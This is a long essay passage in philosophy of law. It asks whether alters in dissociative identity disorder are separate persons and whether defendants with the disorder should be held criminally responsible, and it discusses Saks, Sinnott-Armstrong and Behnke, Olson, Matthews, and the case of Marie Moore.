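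Dennett offered these as necessary conditions and found it hard to say whether they were sufficient together, so an alter might meet all six and still not be a person. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke raise a more serious objection with an ordinary man called Norm. They use the name "NormPart" for the part of Norm that consists of his life on one particular day, or in one particular mood. NormPart talks, reasons, is self-conscious and has a right not to be hurt, because all of this is true of Norm at the time. NormPart therefore meets every condition, but nobody thinks that Norm is many people, one for each day or mood. If Jennifer is a part of Grimsley's life as NormPart is a part of Norm's, she will meet the conditions too.

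They argue that the mistake is to use Dennett's conditions to count persons, which he never meant them to do. The conditions distinguish persons from plants, objects and lower animals, but they cannot determine how many persons there are. Someone who learns that Mark Twain is a rational, self-conscious language user, and that Samuel Clemens is one too, still does not know whether Twain and Clemens are the same man. Olson makes the same objection to a very similar list by Wilkes. Olson meets her conditions and so does the author of his essay, but it does not follow that they are two people.

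In addition to Dennett's conditions, Saks points out that alters have distinct senses of self, their own life histories and memories, different characters and even different bodily responses, and that they see one another as separate people. Ordinary moods are not like this. When Norm is gloomy on Monday, he still thinks of the cheerful man he was on Sunday as himself. These differences make NormPart a poor model of an alter, but they do not save the argument based on Dennett's conditions, because Saks's case now depends mostly on the sense of self. People can be wrong about who they are, so she still has to show that a separate sense of self makes a separate person.

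### Body and brain

To show that Robin and Jennifer are two people, Saks needs a necessary condition of personal identity that they fail. A necessary condition is one that X and Y must meet to be the same person. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke look for a sufficient condition that Robin and Jennifer meet. Meeting a sufficient condition guarantees that X and Y are the same person, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke don't have to give a complete theory of personal identity.

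People usually recognise one another by their bodies. Someone can lose a limb or change shape with age, so the test is whether the body as a whole is the same, and Robin and Jennifer share one body. But most philosophers since John Locke have rejected this test of identity because of examples like his story of a prince and a cobbler. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke's version, the two men go to sleep in the same castle, and by morning each man's mind is in the other's body. Locke thought that the person in the cobbler's body would now be the prince. If he was right, a person's identity depends on the mind, and alters could be separate persons even though they share a body. Saks uses the story to support this view of alters.

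Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke say the answer depends on how the prince's mind got there. If a surgeon swapped the men's brains, the prince now has the cobbler's body but has kept his own brain. If a hypnotist gave the cobbler the prince's memories and manners, the man is still the cobbler, but confused. In a case they borrow from the philosopher Bernard Gert, a hypnotist convinces a man called Brown that he is Robinson, so that he takes on Robinson's character and claims to have Robinson's memories. A surgeon then moves Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The resulting man looks and behaves like Robinson and believes he is Robinson, but Gert judges that he is really Brown. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke agree, and conclude that having the same working brain is sufficient for being the same person, because mental life depends on the brain.

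Gert's case is a good reply to Saks, since Brown has Robinson's sense of self without being Robinson. However, it is not a perfect match for Jennifer's case. Brown is clearly mistaken because Robinson is a real, separate person. Jennifer does not claim to be anyone who exists outside Grimsley's body, so nobody can show that she is wrong in the same way.

Robin and Jennifer share a brain. It may work differently when a different alter is in control, but anyone's brain works differently during sleep or after several drinks. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke say that Locke's story makes sense only if the mind is a separate thing that can leave the brain behind. Matthews replies that the story requires only that a person's mental life could continue in a second brain that works in nearly the same way. If that is possible, having the same brain is not necessary for being the same person. It might still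 be sufficient, which is all that Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke need.

### Memory

Because many philosophers reject the brain as a criterion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke also consider memory. Several people may remember that Joe jumped off a diving board twenty years ago, but only Joe can remember making the jump. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke call his memory of making it an experiential memory.

Sharing experiential memories cannot be necessary for identity. A man with complete amnesia still has the same parents and children. If identity required a connected chain of memories, he would have become someone new, and so would anyone who had ever had an alcoholic blackout. The gap between Robin's memories and Jennifer's therefore does not show that they are two people. Matthews thinks this argument is hasty, because the man did have memories before he lost them, and a being that never had any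 might not be a person. But requiring a person to have had memories at some point would not separate Robin from Jennifer either, since both have had experiences and remembered them.

Experiential memories may still be sufficient for personal identity. Suppose that on Wednesday Ron remembers eating breakfast on Monday, and that on Thursday he remembers the same breakfast but nothing from Wednesday. Because both memories are of the same experience, they are enough to show that the man who remembered the breakfast on Wednesday is the man who remembers it on Thursday.

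Memories can also converge through a chain. If Ron can only remember the day before, then on Friday he remembers Thursday, on Thursday he remembered Wednesday, and so on. Identity is transitive (if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z), so Ron on Friday is the same man as Ron on Monday, even though he remembers nothing about Monday. Two chains of memory converge when each contains a memory of the same experience.

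The memory test of identity depends on what counts as "the same experience". A hypnotist could give two men, Ron and Don, breakfast experiences that match in every detail, even the angle from which they see the dishes. Their later memories would match too, but they would still be two men. The memories must therefore be of a single experience, which seems to require that one person had it. So to apply the test, we must already know whether Ron and Don were the same person at breakfast. This circularity has led many philosophers to give up on memory as a general test of identity.

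Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think DID avoids the problem because it begins after birth. They imagine a boy, Mel, who is born in 1990, first goes to day care in 1994 and later develops the disorder. On his first day at day care, there is clearly only one Mel. If each of his alters later remembers something that happened to him that day, they are remembering the same experience.

### Character, projects and awareness

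A defender of the multiple persons thesis can reply that a shared brain and shared memories are not enough to make alters one person, and that alters fail some further necessary condition, most obviously sameness of character. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke answer with the example of Joe, a heroin addict whose religious conversion changes almost everything about him. If he became a different person, he could not inherit what his grandfather had left him, and no court could convict him of crimes he had committed as an addict. Criminals could plan to escape punishment by changing their characters. Character also varies by degrees, while a court cannot find someone partly guilty. A wife can still tell her husband that he is not the man she married, because Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke limit their conclusion to the kind of identity that criminal responsibility requires.

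Rovane offers a more precise test based on shared projects. On her account, an individual person exists when a set of thoughts, intentions and similar mental states meets three conditions:

1. The states are rationally related in a way that makes sustained, coordinated activity possible.
2. The set includes commitments to unifying projects that require such activity.
3. These commitments bring with them a commitment to making the whole set rationally unified.

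The test counts Robin and Jennifer as two people if they have separate projects and no commitment to reconciling them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke object that the test gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. A married couple raising children together may meet all three conditions, but they are still two people. Rovane accepts that groups can be persons, but a criminal court could not treat a husband and wife as one defendant. Conversely, an adult may share no projects with the six-year-old she once was, but she is still the same person. A man with severe manic depression may devote himself to his art when manic and see no value in it when depressed and suicidal. He is still one person, and a court may punish him while he is depressed for a crime he committed while manic.

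Rovane could answer that being committed to unity means being open to criticism for lacking it. The man with manic depression is irrational if he does not try to reconcile his aims, whereas Robin may have no more duty to reconcile hers with Jennifer's than with a neighbour's. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke respond that alters are open to this criticism, because otherwise it would be hard to understand why they need treatment. This is one of their weaker replies, since a patient may need treatment simply because she is distressed or keeps losing hours of her day. When Jennifer ruins Robin's plans, Robin is irrational only if the two are the same person, which is the point in dispute.

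Tests based on awareness or control come closest to what defendants say in court. If X and Y are the same person only when X is aware of what Y does, or only when X can control it, then Robin and Jennifer are two people. Gidget is also a different person from the alters who took the baby, if she knew nothing about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reply that neither awareness nor control is necessary for identity over time. A person cannot now control what she did yesterday, and she may have forgotten it, but she is still the person who did it. They compare alters to periods in one person's life, during each of which she is aware of what she is doing and can control it.

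The comparison works best for alters who take turns. It is less convincing when two are conscious at once, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke say only that it is not clear why this should matter. But awareness would still be a strange way to count people, because a host who became co-conscious with an alter for an afternoon would be the same person as that alter until evening, when they would become two people again.

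### The combined condition applied to Robin and Jennifer

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke do not insist that a shared brain or converging memories are sufficient separately. They claim only that the combination is. X and Y are the same person if:

1. X and Y share one whole body, including one whole brain;
2. their chains of experiential memories converge at more than one point; and
3. nobody else, now or ever, has experiential memories that feel exactly like theirs.

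Robin and Jennifer clearly meet the first requirement, and there is no reason to think they fail the third, which excludes cases like Ron and Don. The second is harder to establish. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke say that both alters remember hearing about the lump in Grimsley's breast, but admit that it is "not obvious" whether the two remember any common experience. They think it likely that both can recall something from childhood, such as going to school or being scared when their parents fought. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked the alters. Even sincere answers from them might not settle the question, because a memory that links their chains may now be inaccessible to both.

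Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke also argue that Robin and Jennifer are the same person even if their memories do not converge now. After successful therapy, the two would probably have memories in common and would then be one person. If each is the same person after therapy as before, they must already be the same person now. But someone who thinks alters are persons will not grant that each survives therapy unchanged. She might say that therapy merged two people, or that one of them ceased to exist.

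If the memories never converge, the combined condition does not apply. Robin and Jennifer could still be one person, because identity does not require converging memories.

### Matthews's criticism

Matthews agrees that patients with DID are almost always single persons but rejects this way of showing it. He criticizes a version of the test that Behnke and Sinnott-Armstrong published in 2000, which also combined a shared brain with memory.

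He argues first that the shared brain shows that some person is present, but not how many. Everyone in the debate already accepts that the patient has one brain, and the case is puzzling because that brain seems to support more than one personality.

The argument must then rest on memory, and Matthews offers a counterexample. Gaz is born in 1990 and starts school in 1995. A year later, surgeons divide his brain and put the halves into two similar bodies. Each half is enough to support a person, so there are now two people, even though both remember the same first day at school as Gaz.

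The Gaz example does not refute the combined condition in its 2001 form, because the two people do not share a body or a whole brain, and conditions can be sufficient together even when none is sufficient alone. But it does show that converging memories do little to prove there is only one person, once a single life can branch into two. Supporters of the multiple persons thesis can say that Mel also branched, without surgery, from one child into two people who both remember day care. The only other difference is that Mel's alters share a brain, and supporters deny that one brain means one person.

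Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke could make the more modest claim that shared memories are at least strong evidence of identity, since different people have exactly similar experiential memories only in science fiction. Matthews answers that this inference relies on normal conditions. If a suspect in an ordinary case remembers an experience that the offender had, investigators can assume that the rest of the suspect's mental life matches the offender's too. In DID, a few shared memories may be the only mental connections between alters.

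He also thinks that a few shared memories are not enough to make two alters one person. He cites Derek Parfit, who suggested a threshold based on direct psychological connections, such as memories. Someone remains the same person from one day to the next only if she keeps at least half as many of these connections as almost everybody normally does. A person today might have several thousand such connections to the same person yesterday, so a dozen childhood memories would fall far short.

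This objection is weaker if the amnesia is incomplete. Matthews accepts that an amnesiac can remain the same person, partly because her memories may be temporarily masked rather than gone. Alters' memories could be masked in the same way. Most experiments have failed to confirm the amnesia that patients describe, so Robin and Jennifer may share many more memories than either reports.

### Whether two people could share one body

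Olson defends the one-person view without relying on memory. He imagines a human being whose personality changes every day at midnight. The cheerful, sociable Even is active on even days, and the sullen, withdrawn Odd is active on odd days. Neither can recall what the other does. To learn about Odd's days, Even has to do detective work, such as questioning witnesses or examining the mess Odd left in the bedroom. Both personalities are as complete as the circumstances allow, and no therapy could combine them.

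Shoemaker argues that Even and Odd would be two people. As a functionalist, he defines mental states partly by how they interact with one another to produce behaviour. A desire for chocolate, for example, normally combines with a belief about where the chocolate is and leads someone to fetch it. But Even's desire for chocolate never combines with Odd's belief that there is some in the bottom drawer, just as one stranger's desires never combine with another's beliefs. Even and Odd therefore have two separate systems of mental states, and Shoemaker holds that one person cannot have two. Olson replies that functionalism requires every mental state to belong to a system but does not require every system to have its own thinker.

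Olson's own argument assumes that people are material things. If Even and Odd were two people, they would differ mentally, since on some days Even would be awake and acting while Odd was not. Two material things that differ mentally should also differ in some non-mental way that explains the mental difference. But Even and Odd are made of the same matter, occupy the same place and have the same history. Olson concludes that they are one person, who is cheerful on even days and sullen on odd ones.

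Olson considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. Even and Odd might exist on alternate days, but if Even stops existing whenever he loses consciousness, so does everyone who falls asleep. Or they might be different parts of one brain. In that case, he argues, everyone else would also be a brain or part of one, and no person would be a whole human being. Olson rejects both options and suggests that the number of people is the number of human animals with the right mental abilities.

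Olson admits that he has no good argument for his starting assumption. Someone who thinks a person is more like a computer program than a human body can reject it and hold that one brain might support two people. His argument still helps with the legal cases, because Even and Odd are more completely divided than Robin and Jennifer. If Even and Odd are one person, then Grimsley is too, but if they are two, Grimsley could still be one, because her alters may be much less separate.

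### Whether the law needs an answer

Philosophers still disagree about whether a shared brain is enough to make alters one person, how many memories alters must share to be one person, and whether people are material things. Courts have to decide cases in the meantime, and two arguments suggest they can do so without settling these questions.

Braude thinks that counting persons is the wrong way to settle responsibility. According to Matthews, Braude argued in 1996 that identity over time is irrelevant to moral responsibility, which depends on whether the agent controlled the act and could judge whether it was right. Matthews accepts that identity is never enough to make someone responsible but insists that it is always necessary. If Jennifer alone drove the car and Robin is a different person, no fact about Jennifer's self-control or moral judgement could make Robin guilty of driving it.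 A court that starts with Braude's questions therefore assumes that the defendant and the driver are the same person. Braude can accept that assumption because he believes that each patient is one person, but Saks cannot be expected to.

The other argument comes from scepticism about personal identity. Philosophers influenced by David Hume and Parfit consider the idea of absolute personal identity incoherent, so they see no point in asking whether Robin and Jennifer are really the same person. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke do not take a side, but they argue that scepticism would not help the defence. Robin complains that a court is punishing her for what a different person did, and that complaint makes no sense if the question of whether two alters are the same person is meaningless.

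The law would still need to decide which mental states belong to one defendant. It could create an artificial category for this, as it does in many other areas. The state cannot lock up Jennifer without locking up Robin, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke conclude that, for practical reasons, it must treat all the alters in one body as parts of one person.

This answers the claim that Robin is literally someone else, but not every objection to punishing her. Parfit thought that psychological connections matter even if identity does not, and the connections between two alters may be weak. A defendant could therefore argue that she is too loosely connected to the alter who committed the crime to deserve punishment, without claiming to be a different person. The practical point about prison could also support the opposite conclusion. Because the state cannot punish Jennifer without punishing Robin,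 Saks would have it punish neither unless Robin was also to blame.

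## The argument that innocent alters must not be punished

In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), a book she wrote with Stephen Behnke, Elyn Saks argues that courts should excuse most defendants who have DID. Behnke rejects this conclusion. Her main argument has three premises:

1. An alter can be innocent of a crime that another alter committed.
2. The state must not punish an innocent person, or an innocent being that is sufficiently like a person.
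3. Prison punishes every alter in the body.

If all three are true, a court should excuse a defendant who has an innocent alter, even if her other alters are guilty.

Bird, one of Bridget Denny-Shaffer's alters, illustrates what Saks means by innocence. According to the expert evidence, Bird neither took part in the kidnapping nor knew about it. Anyone would call a neighbour innocent if the same were true of them. The premise is controversial only because it applies the word to an alter rather than to the whole patient.

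Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke connect Saks's argument against punishing innocent alters to a much older maxim, that ten guilty people should go free rather than one innocent person go to jail. The maxim is usually about the risk of convicting someone by mistake. Courts cannot always tell who is guilty, so they demand strong proof and accept that some guilty people will escape. In Saks's cases, however, a court could be certain that Bird was innocent and send Bird to prison anyway. If Bird counts as a person, knowingly imprisoning Bird is harder to defend than an honest error.

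### The conjoined twins, and Pete and Paul

Saks compares the defendant to conjoined twins, one of whom commits a crime. If the innocent twin did not help and could not have prevented it, most people would think it wrong to imprison the pair, even though sparing them would leave the guilty twin unpunished. The example supports the claim that the state may not punish an innocent person just for sharing a body with the offender.

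The comparison with two-headed conjoined twins does not help to show that alters are like persons, because the twins have two brains and nobody doubts that they are two people. Someone who thinks that Robin and Jennifer are one person can agree with Saks about the twins and still convict Grimsley.

Her example of Pete and Paul is closer to dissociative identity disorder because it involves only one body and one brain. A drug replaces a gentle character with a violent one. If the violent character commits a crime and the gentle one then returns, it seems unfair to send the gentle one to prison. That reaction suggests that people consider character and point of view, not only which body committed the crime, when they decide who deserves punishment.

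However, the reaction can also be explained without supposing that the drug created a second person. Criminal law already excuses some people who commit crimes after someone else has drugged them without their knowledge, and it does so while treating them as the same person throughout. The example is less persuasive if the gentle man took the drug on purpose, knowing what it would do. Most people would then blame him for the violence because he chose to bring the violent character about, even though the two characters are just as different as before.

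The example of the drugged man also has to be reconciled with that of Joe, the converted heroin addict, whom courts would still convict of his old crimes. A defender of Saks can reply that Joe remembers his old life and changed for reasons that made sense to him, whereas the drug interrupts one character and substitutes another. Patients with DID are more like the drugged man, since they do not choose their switches. But this is a difference in control, which could justify excusing the patient even if she is one person throughout.

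### Why the state cannot punish only the guilty alter

Saks thinks that when some alters are guilty and others innocent, punishing only the guilty ones is sound in theory but impossible in practice. Rina and Bird share a body, so a prison cannot hold one while the other is free. It might try to hold Denny-Shaffer only while Rina was in control and release her whenever Bird took over, but the guards would have to recognise every switch. Many switches are hard to see, and Rina would have a strong reason to imitate Bird.

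Saks rejects the idea that a judge can aim punishment at one alter by intention alone. On that view, a judge could sentence Rina, intend no punishment for Bird, and regard Bird's years in prison as an unfortunate side effect, of the kind the state accepts whenever it imprisons a parent and the children suffer too. But a judge could equally well say that the sentence was meant only for the guilty one of Saks's twins, and the other would still spend the same nights in the same cell. Bird and the innocent twin would be imprisoned themselves, while a prisoner's children suffer from losing a parent.

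This raises a difficulty for Saks as well, because excusing the defendant may not set the innocent alter free. Billy Milligan spent about a decade in psychiatric hospitals after his acquittal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke point out that the state cannot commit one alter to a hospital without committing the others. Saks's argument therefore depends on a moral difference between punishing Bird and confining Bird for treatment or public safety. There is such a difference, since the state may quarantine people with a dangerous infection without blaming them for anything. But if the main objection to punishment is that Bird would lose ten years of freedom, ten years in a locked ward would be almost as bad.

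### Saks's rule

Saks proposes that courts excuse a defendant with DID unless every alter, other than fragments, knew of the crime and acquiesced in it. A fragment is an alter with a very limited mental life, such as one that carries a single memory or emotion. Saks protects alters because they resemble persons, so the rule leaves out fragments, which hardly do.

Without this restriction, the rule would excuse nearly everyone with a complicated case of the disorder. The psychiatrist John Beahrs notes that alters can number in the tens or hundreds, and at least one of them is likely to have taken no part in the crime. But with the restriction, courts must make the difficult decision of which alters are developed enough to count. Behnke's list of Denny-Shaffer's alters includes a part that was "female and little" and had no name. If all the others had joined in the kidnapping, the verdict might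 depend on whether this part counted.

Denny-Shaffer's actual case is easier. According to Behnke, Saks would excuse her because alters such as Bird and Paul knew nothing of the kidnapping. Their innocence would be enough even if the host, Gidget, had helped to plan it.

An alter acquiesces in a crime if she takes part in it, or if she knows of it and fails to make a reasonable and safe attempt to stop it. The second condition creates a duty to intervene, but she only has to try, so an alter who tries to regain control and fails is still innocent. She also does not have to endanger herself. One alter may threaten to harm another, and because they share a body, carrying out the threat could kill them both. An alter who stays silent because of such a threat may have had no safe way to act.

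Hindley's example of Abe and Bob, two alters of one man, shows what the duty adds. Bob beats a stranger in a bar. If Abe, the gentle host, knows nothing about it, Saks would excuse the man. If Abe watches and could easily have taken control, she would convict him. If Abe watches but is helpless, she would excuse him. Her approach therefore resolves this last case, which the host test handles badly.

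The duty is stricter than the one the law places on strangers. In most American jurisdictions, someone who watches a crime and does nothing has committed no offence unless he has a special relationship to the victim or the offender, as a parent has to a child. Saks would let the state punish Abe, along with Bob, for an omission that would not be a crime if Abe were another customer in the bar. The best justification is that Abe's relationship to Bob is closer than any the law already recognises, and that Abe may be the only one who can stop Bob. But this is hard to reconcile with the analogy between alters and separate persons, because it relies on how much Abe and Bob share.

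Saks also allows an exception modelled on corporate liability. A court can convict and fine a company even though many of its shareholders and employees knew nothing about the crime and will bear part of the cost. Saks would likewise sometimes allow a court to convict a defendant who has an innocent alter, but with a reduced penalty.

The exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of Saks's argument. Unlike a shareholder, who loses money and can sell his shares, an innocent alter loses her freedom and cannot leave. A shorter sentence reduces the injustice to her, but if the state must never punish the innocent, it must not give them even a short sentence. By allowing the exception, Saks accepts that other considerations can sometimes outweigh an innocent alter's interests. Her opponents can then ask why they should not do so more often, particularly when the crime is murder and the innocent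 alter appears only rarely.

### Her case against the courts' tests

Saks believes her rule follows from what courts already do. When judges apply the alter-in-control test, they examine whether Rina was conscious, what she wanted and whether she knew her act was wrong. Saks argues that they are treating Rina as a person, who may be guilty or innocent, while ignoring Bird, who has an equally good claim to be a person. She thinks this is inconsistent, because if one alter can be guilty, another can be innocent, and the court should not punish the innocent one.

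Saks regards the host test as arbitrary because it protects an innocent Gidget but not an equally innocent Bird. Which alter is host may change over time, and other alters may be just as prominent in the patient's mental life. Being in control for most of the week has no obvious connection to whether an alter deserves protection from punishment. Saks thinks the judges in Denny-Shaffer's case were right to look beyond the alters who took the baby, but did not go far enough.

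The charge of inconsistency is convincing, but a court can remove the inconsistency either by treating every alter like a person, as Saks recommends, or by treating none of them like one, as Behnke does. Which solution is better depends on what alters are, and Saks's criticism of the tests gives no reason to prefer hers.

### Marie Moore and Billy

Saks's rule would not excuse everyone with the disorder. She would convict Marie Moore, whose case the Supreme Court of New Jersey describes in detail in *State v. Moore* (1988). In 1981 Moore was 35 and lived in Paterson, New Jersey, and several local children spent much of their time at her apartment. Over the next two years she directed a teenage boy, Ricky Flores, to beat and torture members of the household. One of them, a girl named Theresa Feury, died, and in December 1983 the police found her body in a crawl space behind a bedroom wall.

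Moore attributed the orders to "Billy". In September 1981 she told the children, falsely, that the singer Billy Joel was her former husband, belonged to the mafia and would hurt their families if they disobeyed. At first Billy gave his instructions by telephone, and Moore passed them on. Around 25 October she told the household that Billy's men had injected her with a drug that would let him speak through her. She covered her face with her hands, took them away and announced that she was Billy. Her voice became deeper and colder, and she swore, which she had not done before. The telephone calls then stopped.

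At her trial in 1984, three defence experts testified that she had multiple personality disorder and was legally insane, while three prosecution experts said she was malingering. The jury rejected the insanity defence on every count, convicted her of murder and sentenced her to death.

Under Saks's rule, a court could accept that Billy was an alter and still convict. For about six weeks before Billy first appeared in her body, Moore ran the system of punishments in her own voice. She could also have faked the calls without a second personality, because she had worked as a telephone operator and knew how to make her own phone ring. If she did, Marie took part in the abuse from the beginning.

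Moore also had many safe opportunities to stop the abuse. After one girl escaped in November 1981, caseworkers came to ask about the beatings, and Moore calmly told them the girl might be fantasising. In June 1982 a caseworker and a detective saw bruises on Theresa's body, and Moore said Theresa must have fallen at school. She hid Flores in a crawl space when people came looking for him. An alter who was frightened of Billy and wanted the abuse to end could have asked any of these visitors for help.

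Moore's statements weaken the defence further. On 28 December 1983 she told investigators that Billy was in her head and that she would not remember what she did as Billy. But she also said that Billy had played no part in Theresa's death and had not been present, and if that is true, she cannot blame him for it. She added that she had not become Billy since Flores left, but two sisters believed they had seen the change themselves. One lived with her after Flores's arrest, and the other visited daily.

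Testimony from defence experts complicates Saks's verdict. They described Billy, the alter they held responsible, as psychotic and delusional, and an insane alter may be as blameless as an ignorant one. If a jury believed them, a court applying the rule would have to decide whether Billy's insanity was a reason to excuse Moore, even though Marie had acquiesced. If the jury instead accepted the prosecution's evidence that Billy was a guise, this problem would not arise, but there would be no alters to examine.

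The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial without adopting any rule about innocent alters. It found that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on diminished capacity and let it consider manslaughter. It also reversed the death sentence, partly because the evidence did not show that Moore had killed Theresa "by her own conduct", which the death penalty required.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

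Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke object that the argument begs the question. The argument is that Robin should not answer for what Jennifer did, because Robin could not control her. This would be a good reason if they were two people, but if lack of control over a past self removed responsibility, "all criminals would go free". Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think that lack of control over a past alter does not remove responsibility either, provided that the alter could control the act when she committed it.

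Saks argues that alters resemble persons, citing their separate memories, characters and senses of self. Her second premise does not require them to be literally persons. If they do not even resemble persons, she has another argument, which treats the defendant as a single person whose mind is too divided for the crime to represent that person as a whole.

Saks's appeal to resemblance makes her position easier to defend, but it leaves open which resemblances matter. Robin would experience prison as punishment for something she did not do, but an ordinary defendant with amnesia may feel the same, and the law punishes him anyway. Saks therefore needs a feature that Robin has and the amnesiac lacks. The best candidate is that Jennifer, who has a separate point of view, made the decision and Robin had no part in it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke accuse Saks of assuming that this point of view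 belongs to someone other than Robin.

### Whether excusing patients harms them

Beahrs objects on medical grounds. He accepts that patients sincerely feel helpless, but he thinks they keep their basic abilities, including self-control, without being aware of it. A patient whose therapist takes the helplessness literally and tries to rescue her may become more dependent, more distressed and more likely to act destructively. Beahrs therefore recommends that therapists expect patients to restrain their dangerous impulses and seek emergency help if they cannot. He believes excusing patients from criminal responsibility reinforces the disorder, while holding them fully accountable helps them recover. Behnke similarly warns that treating alters like persons deepens the split that therapy should repair.

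Beahrs cites pilot data in favour of making patients responsible for their own safety and for the direction of their treatment, but these data concern therapy and do not show that patients improve in prison. A therapist can hold a patient accountable without asking a court to convict her. If Bird is innocent, the hope that prison would help the patient does not make it fair to punish Bird. Patients also have responsibilities under Saks's rule, since alters who know about a planned crime have to try to stop it. This is similar to what Beahrs wants when he encourages patients to settle their conflicts in "internal board meetings".

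Beahrs's views on suggestion pose a more serious problem for Saks. He cites experiments in which Nicholas Spanos and colleagues altered subtle cues and so changed the character of the "entities" that people reported under hypnosis. Beahrs thinks that therapists may likewise influence how many alters a patient has and how much they know about one another. Under Saks's rule, one more alter who knows nothing of the crime can turn a conviction into an acquittal. Lawyers and sympathetic experts would have a strong incentive to look for such an alter, and their questions might help create it without anyone lying.

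### Whether alters can restrain one another

In *Multiple Personality Disorder*, the psychiatrist August Piper (1994) concludes that court cases involving patients with the disorder raise disturbing questions about personal responsibility. He also thinks alters may be able to restrain one another, which would make fewer of them innocent than Saks supposes. If Robin could have kept Jennifer from driving, describing Robin as a helpless bystander is misleading.

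Saks can accept much of this without changing her rule. If Robin knew that Jennifer was about to drive drunk and could safely have stopped her, Robin acquiesced. Piper's objection affects how many defendants the rule would excuse, which only evidence about patients can settle.

The rule deals less well with an alter who could have taken precautions but did not know about the particular crime. Suppose Robin knows from earlier incidents that Jennifer drinks and drives, but does not give her car keys to a friend. If Jennifer then drives drunk one night, Robin has not acquiesced in that offence, because she did not know of it. Yet courts have held drivers responsible for fatal crashes during epileptic seizures when they knew they were prone to seizures and drove anyway. A similar principle could make Robin partly to blame, but Saks would have to extend the duty to intervene to risks that an alter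 knows about in advance.

Saks originally proposed that courts presume a defendant with the disorder is not responsible, but she later dropped the presumption. It made sense only if the diagnosis was good evidence that at least one alter was innocent. If alters often know what the others are doing and can sometimes stop them, the diagnosis is much weaker evidence of that. In Moore's case, the presumption would have favoured her as soon as a court accepted that Billy was an alter, even though Marie had given the orders, hidden Flores and lied to the people who came to help.

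## Whether a divided mind can control its acts

Saks's case for protecting innocent alters depends on alters resembling persons. Even if they don't, and Robin and Jennifer are simply two states of one woman, Saks thinks courts should excuse many defendants with DID, because a person's mind may be too divided for that person to deserve blame for what she does. Other writers reach similar conclusions without treating alters as anything like persons.

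### The argument from dissociation

On this version of Saks's view, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke describe it, parts of one person "crystallize" into what look like separate personalities. When one of them is in control, the person makes decisions with much of herself left out, so a crime may not represent her as a whole. Saks finds support for excusing her in two conditions that the law already accepts as excuses:

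1. The law excuses people who act while sleepwalking or under posthypnotic suggestion.
2. It excuses them because their minds are divided, so that much of the person plays no part in the act.
3. The mind of someone with DID is divided in the same way.

If all three premises are true, the law should excuse her too. The second is the most doubtful, because sleepwalkers have other impairments besides a divided mind. A man who knocks his wife over while sleepwalking may not realize that she is there or that he has hurt her. Phyllis Kirkland, by contrast, put on a wig and sunglasses to rob a bank. If courts excuse the sleepwalker because he does not know what he is doing, the precedent does not help a defendant who knew what she was doing.

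Posthypnotic suggestion is a better comparison, since the subject may be awake, talk sensibly and carry out a complicated instruction. But someone else gave the instruction. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal statutes, counts acts under hypnosis as involuntary, and its drafters stressed how dependent and helpless the subject is. Nobody had instructed Kirkland to rob a bank. To show that having a divided mind is an excuse by itself, Saks needs an example of someone who is awake, understands what he is doing and is not following another person's instructions.

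### A drug that leaves only anger

Saks imagines a drug that blocks everything in a person except his anger. The anger was already part of him, unlike the violent character in her example of Pete and Paul, so we are not tempted to say that a new person has appeared.

Suppose he punches a colleague while the drug is working. He knows that he is hitting someone, and may even be able to say that hitting people is wrong. But his affection for the colleague, his fear of losing his job and his dislike of violence do not influence him. It seems harsh to blame him, although he is neither asleep nor deluded.

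Saks distinguishes traits that a person cannot access from traits that anger merely outweighs, and uses this distinction to answer the objection that the law does not excuse people who act out of anger. A man in an ordinary rage can still draw on the rest of his character. If someone reminds him that his children are watching, he may lower his fist, and if he doesn't, he has ignored something that could have stopped him. The drugged man would understand the reminder but not care about it.

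The distinction is plausible, but it is partly a matter of degree. Intense rage also makes it harder to think about anything else. Anglo-American law has traditionally reduced murder to manslaughter when the victim provoked the killer, rather than acquitting him. Someone could therefore accept Saks's judgement about the drug and still think that a partly divided mind deserves only a partial excuse.

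As with Pete and Paul, people may excuse the man only because someone drugged him. Saks can remove this complication by supposing that an illness had the same effect. The man would still seem less blameworthy than an ordinary angry man, so the wall appears to reduce his blame.

A more serious difficulty is that many alters have much more than a single emotion. Jennifer, whom Grimsley described as impulsive, angry, fearful and anxious, is fairly close to the drugged man. The "bad" personality that William Kirby's psychiatrist described is not, because Kirby's long fraud required someone who could weigh risks and change his plans.

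This creates a tension between Saks's two arguments. The argument about innocent alters is strongest when alters are rational, self-aware and able to act morally, while the argument from dissociation is strongest when the alter in control has hardly any of these abilities and is little more than an impulse. A defendant may be able to use one argument or the other, but the facts that support one tend to weaken the other.

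It is also unclear how many other defendants the argument would excuse. *Does Someone with Dissociative Identity Disorder Have Agency When Their Alter Commits a Crime* (Atkins, 2022) notes that dissociation is not uncommon in violent crimes, though it makes only a limited contribution to violence overall. A man who felt detached and dreamlike during a stabbing could also claim that part of him was missing. Saks can limit the excuse to deep and lasting divisions, but a court would then need a way to measure how deep a division was.

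### Knowledge and control at the time

Behnke and Sinnott-Armstrong set out an alternative test in *Responsibility in Cases of Multiple Personality Disorder* (2000). According to Matthews, DID fails as a defence under this test, other things being equal, if the defendant is the same person who committed the crime and that person was sane at the time.

They think that alters in one body always meet the first condition in real cases, so the verdict normally depends on the second. A year later they wrote that the question is "not how divided the person was" but whether she knew, appreciated or could control what she was doing, depending on the jurisdiction.

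They can also accept the precedents that Saks relies on. A sleepwalker lacks the relevant knowledge or control, so he is not responsible, and a divided mind at most causes that lack. Bridget Denny-Shaffer's mind was also divided, but they believe that she could have stopped herself from taking the baby while in the state in which she took it.

Their 2000 paper lists patients' suggestibility and the reliability of defendants' reports among the problems the disorder raises. Their test has a practical advantage here because it relies less on what a defendant says about absent parts of herself than the host test or Saks's argument does.

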